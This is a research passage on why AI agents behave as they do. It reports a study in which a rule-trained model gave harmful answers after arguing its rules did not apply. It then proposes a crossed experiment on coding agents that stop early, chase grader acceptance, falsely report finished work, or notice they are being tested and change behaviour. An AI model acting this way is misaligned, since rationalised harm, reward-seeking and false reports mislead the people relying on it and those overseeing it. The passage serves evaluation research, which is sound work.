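The reason a model gives for an action need not be its cause. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a set of rules that included avoiding serious harm. They then rewarded this model and the original for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After this training, both gave harmful answers at about the same rate. The model trained on the rules argued that the rules didn't apply before giving 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original.

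The same reward produced similar behaviour in both models, but the models explained it differently. The earlier training in rules probably affected how the model justified its answers more than whether it gave them. Khursheed and colleagues also started the model's reasoning with a reminder of its rules, but this didn't bring harmful answers close to their original level. An agent that invents a time constraint before stopping could similarly be justifying a decision that has some other cause.

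### A crossed design for one coding task

The changes described above are most useful in combination. Imagine that researchers save a coding run at a point where the program contains a fault that the agent hasn't noticed, and restart it many times. They vary three things:

- **Cost.** Further work is either expensive or cheap, for example because each test takes ten minutes or one minute of a limited budget.
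- **Grader.** The agent believes either that the grader reads only its final report or that the grader runs hidden tests.
- **Evidence.** The agent sees only passing checks, or also an accurate estimate that 40% of such programs contain a fault, or a check that fails.

This gives 12 conditions. The table shows what each explanation predicts. The agent stops unless the entry says it continues.

| Explanation | Passing checks only | Accurate estimate | Failing check |
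|---|---|---|---|
| Large penalty for further work | Continues if work is cheap | Continues if work is cheap | Continues |
| Seeks the grader's acceptance | Continues if there are hidden tests | Continues if there are hidden tests | Continues if there are hidden tests |
| Overconfident | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Overconfident and seeks acceptance | Stops | Continues if there are hidden tests | Continues if there are hidden tests |
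| Accepts a 0.60 chance of correct code | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Habit of stopping at this point | Stops | Stops | Stops |

These predictions assume that more work would raise the chance of correct code from 0.60 to 0.70, or from 0 to 0.50 once a failing check reveals the fault. For the agent with a large penalty on work, continuing counts as a loss of 0.12 when the penalty is set high and 0.06 when it is set low. The acceptance-seeking and overconfident agents have the same penalties as B and C in the earlier example. The overconfident agents expect more work to gain them only 0.01 until they see the new evidence.

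Researchers need to test the two changes together as well as separately because, under the fourth explanation, an agent is both overconfident and seeking acceptance. Such an agent will stop if researchers announce hidden tests without giving it new evidence, because it thinks its code will pass. It will also stop if they show it a failing check but let it believe that nobody will run the code. It continues only when they both announce hidden tests and show it a failing check, so changing one thing at a time would make it look as if it were stopping out of habit.

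Researchers should record the agent's final report as well as its decision to stop, since a penalty for further work can't explain why an agent would falsely report that it finished. The harness must also make it as easy to report an unfinished task as a finished one.

These experiments need several controls. Announcing hidden tests may also suggest that the user cares more about correctness, so the experiment should give users the opposite preference, as Højmark and colleagues did. Researchers should hold the agent's notes fixed when they change the evidence, since a confident note can outweigh a failing check. They should also ask separate copies of the agent what the grader will do, how likely the code is to be correct and how much effort further work would take, because asking during the run might prompt the agent to check its work. Finally, testing irrelevant prompt changes of similar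 length would show whether the agent responds to any new text.

Researchers need about 100 runs in each group, or 1,200 for the full design, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between stopping in 60% of runs and stopping in 40%. They would then have to repeat the experiment on other tasks and compare conditions within each task, because a pattern on one program might not hold for another.

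The agent may also recognise that it is in an experiment. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models doing so when the prompt stated what graders and users preferred. One model chose what users wanted because it thought the real graders would reward that, so a reward-seeking model looked as if it was serving users. GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the graders' and users' preferences as a test and submitted the code that users preferred.

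In the crossed design, an acceptance-seeking agent that suspects a hidden check in every condition would continue in all 12, so it would look just like a careful agent with a small penalty for further work. Training the belief into the model makes the manipulation less obvious, but Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models may come to notice that too. Researchers could use agents' reasoning and activations to estimate how often they suspect a test, but excluding the runs in which they do could bias the results if suspicion is more common in some conditions.
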